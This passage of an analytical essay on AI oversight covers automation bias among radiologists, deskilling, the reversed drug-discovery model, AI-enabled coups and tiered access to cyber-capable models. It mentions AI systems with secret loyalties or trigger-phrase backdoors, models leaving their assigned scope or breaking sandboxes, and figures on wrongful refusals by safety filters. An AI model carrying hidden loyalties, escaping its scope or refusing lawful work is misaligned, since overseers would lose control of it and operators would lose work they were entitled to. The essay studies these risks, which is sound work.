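Milli and colleagues suggest detecting such gaps with a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders. For each order, it also works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever received. A robot with a complete model would nearly always have obeyed. If this robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, the check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience for now.

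A system without a model of humans can't make these corrections. That may be a small loss for now, since a system with a wrong model can do more harm than one that simply obeys.

Both papers treat the operator's decision as independent evidence about what is best for her. In practice, people's judgement moves towards whatever an automated system suggests, which psychologists call automation bias.

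### Radiologists who receive wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and rated each on a standard scale of suspicion. For every image, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

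| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't apply directly to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to what they believe is AI advice. Wrong suggestions were also common, appearing with 30 per cent of the later images, and the experiment compared readings with correct and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without AI.

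The results suggest that p in the off-switch game can vary for the same operator, depending on whether the system is right. The radiologists' judgement was worst when the system was wrong, which is when oversight is supposed to help. As a rough illustration, these accuracy figures can replace p in the ±10 example, with one value for good proposals and another for bad ones. The gain from deferring is then 0.76 for the very experienced radiologists and −0.43 for the inexperienced ones.

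A later study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026), tested ten readers from the British health service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, in cases where the tool had missed the cancer, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader finds) fell from 71 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images.

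The readers dealt better with false alarms. With the tool, they cleared 39 per cent of the healthy cases it had wrongly marked, compared with 21 per cent without it. The test was small, and the tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, so the figures can't show how many cancers readers would miss in ordinary screening.

False alarms can mislead less experienced people, though. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers searched brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On some scans, an AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI's marks, but only 23 per cent with them. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable with or without the marks.

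Experience may protect people better against an AI system's false alarms than against its misses. An expert can examine an area the system has marked and reject it, but a cancer the system missed has no mark to examine. The evidence for this comes from small groups of readers, and the tasks differed.

AI advice can still improve results overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and distinguished the two groups better with an approved AI tool than without it. A narrow tool can therefore help its operators find more cancers on average while making them less likely to find the ones the tool misses. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of the opposite mistake, algorithmic aversion, in which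 people reject the information an AI provides.

### Loss of skill

An operator who relies on a narrow system might lose the skill she needs to notice its mistakes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced a program that marks likely growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the program was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it in the three months after.

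The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so inexperience can't explain the fall. But the study was observational. The patients in the two periods differed in age and sex, though the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for these differences. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioning against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

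A Norwegian trial didn't find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar program. It measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before | With the program | After its removal |
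|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program significantly improved only the inexperienced doctors' results, and only while they were using it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the program's removal were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but the Polish interval is 0.53 to 0.89, so both studies are compatible with a smaller loss of skill. The two studies also used different programs and counted different growths.

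Using AI during training may help operators. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with a detection program later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

### People and AI systems together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments that compared people working with an AI system against people alone and the AI alone. Most of the experiments used older, non-generative AI. On average, people did better with AI than without it (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed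 the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed up in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to collect and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, such as language models. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.35). The first figure comes from 1,955 comparisons and the second from only 171, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself.

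Suppose the director picks a good enzyme 70 per cent of the time, the system 90 per cent, and the two together 80 per cent. The system's help has improved her choices, but the laboratory would have got more good enzymes by following the system's list. The same happens in the off-switch game when p is too low, because a less reliable operator overrules too many good proposals and lets too many bad ones through.

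The newer analysis also found that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The laboratory could therefore let the system rank the enzymes while the director decides which plastic to target and how much to spend, so she doesn't have to second-guess each ranking. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that dividing the work may not be what improved the results, because the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways. Their AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

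Even a fairly unreliable operator can also be worth having to guard against rare, severe mistakes, apart from any effect on average performance. Most of these experiments provide little evidence about such mistakes, because they measured things like accuracy, speed or creative quality.

### Policies that rely on human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring human oversight. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people can't provide the protection these policies promise. He adds that the policies can make matters worse, because officials who believe a reviewer will catch mistakes examine the algorithm less carefully. An agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

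If Green is right, an operator could keep formal control of a narrow system while the system in effect makes the decisions. This could happen without the system manipulating her or escaping, because she would approve what it proposed. The mammography experiments support part of his argument, since when the suggestion was wrong, most of the radiologists' ratings were wrong too. But the very experienced radiologists still got 45.5 per cent of those ratings right. Expert oversight therefore gives some protection, but it is weak, and before relying on its own reviewers an agency would have to measure how many mistakes they catch.

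One response is to train operators. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which covers what doctors should know before adopting AI, their core training, and how they stay competent. Experts agreed on the curriculum through a formal consensus process, which did not test whether it works. Warnings alone may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even when warned that the system was unreliable.

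Designers can also change how a system presents its output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 36.1 per cent of the cases the researchers had manipulated. The rate fell to 17.8 per cent when the system also displayed a heatmap highlighting the areas of an image that most influenced its advice. Without heatmaps, the rate was 41.7 per cent for the least experienced radiologists and 30.0 per cent for the most experienced, a smaller difference than the heatmap made. Dratsch suggests showing how probable each output is and making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America.

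However, extra information takes time to read. In the British experiment, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. An explanation could also be used to persuade the operator if the system's score depended on the operator's approval.

A second reviewer is much more useful if she doesn't see the AI's advice. Suppose two readers examine a cancer that the tool has missed, and either one can call the patient back. If each reader has the median sensitivity from the British experiment and their mistakes are independent, two readers with the tool find 63 per cent of these cancers, fewer than the 71 per cent that one reader finds without it. The pair's figure rises to 82 per cent if one of them works without the tool, and to 92 per cent if both do. Real readers often miss the same difficult cancers, so the actual benefit would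 be smaller, and a second reader also adds false alarms.

The most reliable way to depend less on the operator's competence is to choose tasks whose results an instrument can check, such as ranking enzymes. If the system ranks a useless enzyme first, measuring that enzyme will show the error within days. Radiologists often have to wait much longer. The British experiment used three years of follow-up to confirm that a mammogram was normal.

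If the laboratory tests only the candidates that the system recommends, it won't find out when the system has rejected a good enzyme, just as readers tended to overlook the cancers that the tool hadn't marked. The laboratory could also test a random sample of the rejected candidates. If 5 per cent of them are good, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one good enzyme. But no instrument can measure whether the director should have been working on a different plastic.

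### Whether narrow systems are easier to supervise

If narrow systems fail in fewer ways, as Yampolskiy argues, they should be easier to supervise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations of the off-switch game offer some support. Designers can make a machine more willing to defer by making it less certain of what its operator wants, but this also makes it less useful. In the simulations, the loss of usefulness was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from, and the researchers suggest that oversight becomes harder to maintain as decisions become more complex. A system with few options should therefore lose less by deferring. But the simulations model the machine's incentives and don't show whether a person finds a narrow system's mistakes more easily.

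The medical evidence is less encouraging. The mammography and colonoscopy tools each do a single job, and the people supervising them had often done that job for decades. Narrowness limited the kinds of mistake the mammography tool could make, but the readers in the British experiment still missed most of the cancers it missed.

The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues come closest to comparing narrow and general systems. People combined with the older, mostly non-generative systems fell short of the better performer by 0.23, and people combined with generative AI by 0.35. This difference is weak evidence that older systems are easier to work with, because the confidence intervals overlap and the experiments involved different people and tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident language may worsen automation bias, but notes that the studies it reviewed didn't test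 this directly.

Narrowness probably helps an operator more with preparing for mistakes than with spotting individual ones. The director can run the enzyme system on proteins with known activities and measure how often it gives a false alarm or misses a good candidate. If she knows it misses one good enzyme in ten, she can decide how many rejected candidates to test. She can't measure a general agent's mistakes as completely, because she may not think to test for some of them, such as falsified records.

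The operator of a narrow system also needs expertise in fewer subjects. The director knows enzymes, so she is qualified to judge a list of them. If she supervised a general agent that also managed the laboratory's computers and accounts, she would need to recognise suspicious network connections and improper payments too.

Researchers can't infer from either advantage how much better people supervise narrow systems in practice. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of operators the same task, one with a narrow system and the other with a general system that makes the same number of mistakes, and counting how many mistakes each group catches. None of these studies made that comparison.

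## How results depend on what the operator wants

A competent operator gets more of what she wants from a system she controls, but this benefits other people only if what she wants is good for them. The off-switch game counts only an action's value to her. If she is developing a poison, better judgement on her part and a system that reliably follows her orders both make the outcome worse for everyone else.

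Restricting the system to a narrow domain doesn't help when the harm lies inside that domain.

### A drug-discovery model with its objective reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, uses AI to generate molecules that might work as medicines. The organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland invited the company to talk about how people could misuse such software. To prepare, Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that within hours the software had generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules. The researchers made none of them. They had worked on AI for human health for decades, and wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us".

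The software in this case did exactly what its operators asked, so they never lost control of it. Its developers couldn't have made it safe by removing an unneeded skill, because a model has to predict which molecules are toxic in order to avoid them. An operator with other aims can use the same predictions to find toxic molecules.

The molecules' toxicity was only a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, not how toxic any particular molecule is. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, went further and called the threat an "unreasonable spectre", because the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software added much danger. A person with a list of molecules still has to make one, and someone able to do that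 could choose a known poison. But the objection doesn't affect the point that the software's results depend on the operator's aims, which would hold even if the molecules had been harmless.

### Restrictions on biological models

Urbina and colleagues recommended that developers offer such models through a public interface and release the code and data only on request, which gives developers some control over how people use the models. They also wanted a hotline for reporting anyone who develops toxic molecules for purposes other than treatment. They later briefed the White House's science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

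Some developers of biological models have since restricted the models themselves. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, filtered its training data to exclude the sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants, animals and people. Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested the exclusion and found that it isn't a dependable safeguard on its own.

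That result looks worse than those of the filtering experiments on language models, in which the missing knowledge was hard to restore. The results aren't directly comparable, because the models learned from different kinds of data and the researchers measured different abilities. Still, filtering that worked for text about biology may not work for biological sequences.

Another drawback of leaving data out is that it affects every operator equally, so a team designing a vaccine loses the same knowledge as someone planning an attack. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that the same biological model can often be used for both treatment and harm, and discusses weighing a model's risks and benefits early, before the only choice left is who may use it.

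Companies that run a model on their own computers can instead choose who uses it. Anthropic's general release of its strongest model blocks most biology research tasks, but life scientists can apply for a version that blocks fewer of them. The developer then has to judge each applicant's aims, which is harder than judging a data set.

### Why obedient systems could concentrate power

The Urbina case involved a few people and a list of molecules. An obedient system could do more damage if its operator already has power. Rulers and executives have always depended on people who can refuse to carry out their orders, and an obedient system could replace those people.

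Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove a limit on individual power, the need for other people's cooperation. *AI-enabled coups*, their summary of the report, points out that even dictators today need soldiers to use armed force and civil servants to govern. If AI systems did this work and obeyed one person, that person would need far fewer people to cooperate. The three authors think the people most likely to attempt a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

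Suppose a plot needs twenty officers, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty comply is 12 per cent. If machines that never refuse replace fifteen of them, it rises to 59 per cent. Real refusals aren't independent, since an officer who expects everyone else to go along is more likely to do so himself, and a plot can often survive one refusal. But replacing officers with such machines still makes the plot more likely to succeed, because the people replaced can no longer refuse, resign or warn a journalist.

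Davidson and colleagues describe two further ways AI could help a small group. A few people could have exclusive access to systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning or breaking into computers. AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve one operator while actually serving whoever built the loyalty in. An army might test such a system for months without finding anything wrong, much as testers would have missed the model that wrote insecure code only when it saw a particular phrase.

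Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that is more broadly capable than people, but their concern also applies to some narrow systems, because some of the jobs that matter most in a coup are fairly narrow. A protein predictor can't replace a civil servant, but a drone that only flies, identifies targets and fires could replace a soldier who might have refused to shoot at a crowd. The drone doesn't need to understand what the crowd wants, and without that understanding it has no basis for refusing. Lacking a model of people makes a system less able to manipulate its operator, but also unable to recognise an order that a decent person would question.

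### Possible checks on the operator

In the abstract of their report, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A plotter who controls one supplier's systems would then face opponents who have comparable systems.

Spreading access works against a monopoly, but it makes things worse if a single user can do great damage. If each organisation with access has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. Spreading access therefore suits abilities that others can defend against, such as planning or finding flaws that a software's owners can fix, but not the design of pathogens, where one misuse could do great damage.

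Requiring several operators to agree makes harmful uses less likely. If each of three people would independently approve a harmful use with a probability of 10 per cent, the probability that all three approve it is 0.1 per cent. But requiring agreement also delays good uses and prevents some of them. If each person wrongly blocks 10 per cent of good uses, again independently, only 73 per cent go ahead. Neither figure is reliable if one person appointed all three, because their decisions are then unlikely to be independent.

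Legal limits could forbid the worst arrangements in advance. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse and audit their systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI and to oversee the leading projects more closely. But people have to enforce the law, and a ruler whose police are AI systems that obey him has little to fear from a court. These rules therefore have to take effect while their enforcement still depends on people he doesn't control.

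Developers could also build systems that refuse unlawful orders, as many armies require of their soldiers. This would restore some of the protection that human staff provide, but the operator would lose some control. The system could mistakenly refuse a lawful order, including an order to stop what it is doing, unless its developers made an exception for shutdown orders.

Wrongful refusals could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the system refuses 90 per cent of unlawful orders and 1 per cent of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it correctly refuses 90 and wrongly refuses 999, so 92 per cent of its refusals are mistakes. An operator who experiences this will want to turn the feature off.

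Restricting a system to a narrow domain also makes it harder for the system to refuse unlawful orders. Whether an order is lawful depends on who gives it, what they intend and what the law says, and a system restricted to enzymes or flying has learned none of this. Its developers could teach it this, which would make it broader and perhaps more able to manipulate people. Or they could keep the system narrow and put a separate filter in front of it, but the operator would then depend on whoever controls the filter.

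Copies of the same AI model will tend to make the same decision, whereas soldiers each make their own. If the model refuses to take part in a coup, the whole force probably refuses, which is better protection than having twenty officers with doubts. But someone who finds a way to remove the refusal from one copy can use it on all the others.

### Who gets the less restricted version

Companies already run filters of this kind on their strongest models, mainly for computer security, and decide which customers can do without them.

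Anthropic released one model in two versions in September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while only vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences could use Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had introduced this arrangement in June. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

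Both versions have had successors since 9 November, but the arrangement remains. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers it, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology. Security teams can still apply for access to Mythos 5.1 as well as 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

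In October Anthropic divided its programme for security professionals into three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted ten multistage hacking exercises five times each, with the filters set for different customers.

| Access | Who qualifies | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
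|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any customer | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | Teams protecting systems they own or maintain | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Teams authorised to attack a system in order to test it | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The model had the same skills in every row, so the operator's status alone accounts for the difference between 0 and 34. Anthropic took these measurements itself, and they don't cover how often people get past the filters by disguising their requests. A third tier, with the fewest blocks, is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for this tier.

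OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*). It had paused the model a month earlier under its safety rules, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Approved security teams can apply to the Daybreak programme, which has a Blue tier for defence and a Red tier for work that includes authorised attacks.

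Daybreak's tiers can differ greatly in the share of requests they complete. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* describes an internal OpenAI test, run before Astra's release, that used requests for advanced attack techniques. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its standard safeguards and 2 per cent through Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and offered through Red, completed 95 per cent.

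On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. It went first to selected Red customers, and OpenAI plans to extend it to all approved ones, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI emphasises in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. In OpenAI's tests the model left that scope in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor. If the figures are accurate (outsiders have verified little so far), this is real progress. Staying within scope also makes the model more useful to anyone who gets access and sets a harmful scope, which is why OpenAI also verifies identities, monitors use, and checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do.

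Tiered access has had clear benefits. Between April and July, Anthropic's first partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems, which they could then fix before attackers found them. Some researchers object that the limits are still too tight for defenders. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports their complaint that Blue puts them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

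Customers also push for fewer interruptions. The founder of one routing company told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its filters interrupted them so often. Anthropic then reduced the interruptions, and Fable 5.2 has about 55 per cent fewer blocks than 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which is possible if most of the removed blocks were mistakes.

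Whether this spreads access or concentrates it depends on the comparison. CyberScoop reports that about 50 organisations received the first Mythos model and that Anthropic later added some 150 in 15 countries, which is far broader than exclusive access for one person. But Anthropic chose the partners named in its *Project Glasswing* (2026), and most were large American companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. ITPro's *Project Glasswing* suggested that the model and its powerful partners could give Anthropic leverage over the US government, whose defence department had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Customers with access also can't veto what other customers do, so the roughly 200 recipients don't limit one another as several operators who must agree would.

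Tiers also work only as long as nobody else can reproduce the model. Anthropic says others train models on Claude's outputs at industrial scale, and that this can copy Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

### Which outcome is worse

Restricting a system so that its operator stays in control makes it less likely that the system will be beyond anyone's control, but may make it more likely that a few people will control it completely. Supporters and opponents of the restriction therefore often disagree about which outcome is worse.

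Those who most fear an uncontrolled system, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, expect a superhuman AI to kill everyone, which nobody could reverse. A tyrant would at least want some people to live, and would have ordinary human wishes that others could appeal to. He would also die eventually, and past dictatorships have ended. The case for preferring a tyrant to such a system assumes that an AI with the wrong goals would be strong enough to defeat everybody, and that human rule, however bad, leaves some chance of recovery.

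Davidson and colleagues' argument casts doubt on the second assumption. Dictatorships have ended partly because soldiers changed sides or workers went on strike, and a ruler with obedient AI systems needs neither soldiers nor workers. His system could also keep following his instructions after his death. Those who worry more about concentrated power can add that it requires only AI that does what it is told, which developers are trying hard to achieve, and someone who wants power, which has been common in history. The AI doesn't need to develop goals of its own. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence on loss of control is weak, but no experiment has measured the risk of an AI-enabled coup either.

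A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the two judgements combine. Suppose that restricting AI to narrow domains lowers the chance of losing control from 5 to 1 per cent, but raises the chance that a few people seize power from 2 to 5 per cent. The restriction is worthwhile unless rule by a few is more than a third worse than loss of control. Someone who considers rule by a few half as bad as loss of control would accept a rise of up to 8 percentage points in the chance of a seizure of power. It is uncertain whether the restriction would raise or lower that chance, because narrow systems carry out any order but can also replace fewer people.

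A coup carried out with AI and a takeover by misaligned AI may not be separate dangers. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter says that if AI systems took over a country on someone's orders and then handed him the power, that would be evidence that the systems do what people want. But the commenter thinks that anyone who attempts such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power themselves, because the plotter has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it at the same time.

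If that is right, people who fear either outcome have a reason to prevent coups that depend on general AI. The argument applies less to narrow systems. A plotter whose drones can only fly and shoot has little reason to fear that they will take power for themselves, so successfully restricting AI to narrow domains would remove a risk that might otherwise deter him.

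## What narrow systems can achieve, alone and in combination

Even if restricting AI systems to narrow domains keeps operators in control, the policy could still fail, because people won't accept the restriction for long if narrow systems do too little for them. Developers can connect several narrow systems to make up for the limits of each one, but the combination may regain the generality that the restriction removed.

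### The usefulness dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI to kill everyone, so they judge a proposed use of AI by whether it would help stop developers from building one. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they discuss a suggestion they often hear, an AI that only outputs proofs of mathematical statements. People would choose the statements, and a trusted program would check the proofs and reject any with mistakes. Hardly anyone would have to read what the AI writes, so it would have little opportunity to persuade anyone.

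Yudkowsky and Soares ask which statement an AI that only finds proofs should prove. They know of no theorem whose proof would stop the next AI from getting hold of a biology laboratory. "I am safe to use" isn't a mathematical statement, and people who could turn it into one would understand intelligence so well that they could probably design a safe AI without the proof. Some defenders of the idea answer that somebody is bound to think of a statement that matters, but finding it is the hard part. Others propose a worldwide ban on every AI except proof-finders. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could work, but all the protection would then come from the ban.

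Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who propose restricting AI to narrow domains imagine an AI confined to proofs when they consider the danger, but one that can change the world when they consider the benefits. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't found any domain that is both narrow and decisive. They point out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had little economic effect in the 1990s, whereas ChatGPT made people expect a great deal, and they attribute the difference to ChatGPT's generality.

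The chess comparison is a little unfair, because chess was never a large part of the economy. AlphaFold is just as narrow and much more useful. But it hasn't given anyone the means to stop a dangerous AI project, so it doesn't refute the claim about decisive effects.

A proof-finder could also be useful without being decisive. Engineers can already formally verify some software, and making proofs easier to find might let them verify much more, including the software that confines AI agents. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through unknown flaws, and formal verification might have found some of them. Somebody would still have to state exactly what the software must never do.

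Many advocates of narrow tools don't expect the tools themselves to stop anyone from building AGI. Aguirre wants governments to do that by limiting computing power, which they could enforce through the few companies that control the supply of specialised chips. The tools would then provide much of what people hope for from AGI in medicine, science and education, and would help people govern AI. Aguirre's proposal is close to the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares say could work. The remaining disagreement is whether tools would satisfy people well enough for the ban to last. The further general systems outperform tools, the more a country or company would gain by breaking the ban.

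In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects benefits to build up from a wide range of AI services, and he doesn't look for one decisive act either. The services would include security services strong enough to constrain dangerous agents that somebody builds later. This approach answers the dilemma only if the services together cover a very wide range. A security service that could constrain a superhuman agent would also need advanced knowledge of computer attacks, which is one of the less reassuring domains for a narrow system.

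### Specialists against general systems

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that specialised systems should perform better than general ones. Every developer has limited data, energy and computation, so covering more tasks leaves less for each. A change that improves a network at one task may also make it worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues note that some large models already send each input to a specialised part of the network. Their main example is AlphaFold, and they expect that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins less well than a protein specialist, unless it contained one.

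Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every possible problem. This is weak support because the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, including many with no pattern to learn, while the tasks people care about have a lot in common. They concede that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, as it did for the small networks that learned a composite task only when also trained on its simpler parts.

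The paper contains no new experiments. Narrow systems' track record varies by domain and is strongest in predicting protein structure. A general agent that needs a protein's shape can run AlphaFold, as a scientist would, and has little reason to work out the shape itself.

In competition mathematics, general models overtook specialized ones within a year. Google DeepMind built two specialized systems, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof. AlphaGeometry combined a program that makes logical deductions with a language model that suggests extra points and lines, and it learned from about 100 million artificial examples, without human proofs. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. In July 2024, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 of 42 points, one short of a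 gold medal. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and one solution took three days.

In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental general model from OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked from the problems' ordinary wording and within the contestants' time limit. The specialized systems kept one advantage, which is that a computer can verify their proofs in Lean. People had to grade the general models' prose proofs, and graders can accept a proof that is wrong.

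OpenAI made a more direct comparison in programming. It trained a version of its o1 model further for programming contests and added hand-designed strategies for choosing among candidate programs. This specialist placed in the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its later general model, o3, had reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems without such strategies. But o3 was also stronger in other ways, so its breadth may not explain the improvement. The specialist also kept o1's general knowledge, so it was not narrow in the sense that matters for control.

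Small models do better in routine agent work, which often doesn't need the strongest system. Researchers at Nvidia argued in 2025 that specialised small language models could take over 40 to 70 per cent of the calls that three open-source agents make to large models. The researchers estimated these figures and didn't measure how well the agents would work after the change. A small model is cheaper to run, but like a large one it is usually trained first on general text, so it may still contain a good deal of knowledge about people.

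The general models won in contests where problems are stated in words and long chains of reasoning help, while AlphaFold's inputs and outputs contain no prose. If that explains the pattern, restricting a system sacrifices the least performance in domains like protein structure, where it also removes the most dangerous abilities. It sacrifices more in software and planning, where a capable system keeps many of those abilities anyway. But there are only a few cases, and Google's work with artificial geometry problems suggests that a narrow system can sometimes do without human data even in a subject people normally learn from books.

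Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal wouldn't satisfy someone who wants narrow systems for safety. Their goal is an AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and they would measure its progress by how fast it learns new tasks. A system's generality includes the tasks it can learn, so theirs would be extremely general. An operator who used it only for work on enzymes would have no assurance that it couldn't also learn persuasion.

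### Why tools may turn into agents

Some developers keep people in charge by building systems that only give advice, as in Karnofsky's tool AI. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that this arrangement is unstable because systems that act outperform systems that advise.

Part of the reason is speed. Suppose one round of enzyme design takes ten days, nine for the system's work and one for the director's review. If the system becomes ten times faster, the round takes 1.9 days, and the review takes up more than half of it. If the system becomes a hundred times faster, the round takes 1.09 days, and skipping the review would cut it to about two hours. As the system gets faster, removing the director therefore saves a larger share of each round. The incentive to do so is weaker if each round also includes five days of growing and testing enzymes, because the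 review is then a much smaller share of the total.

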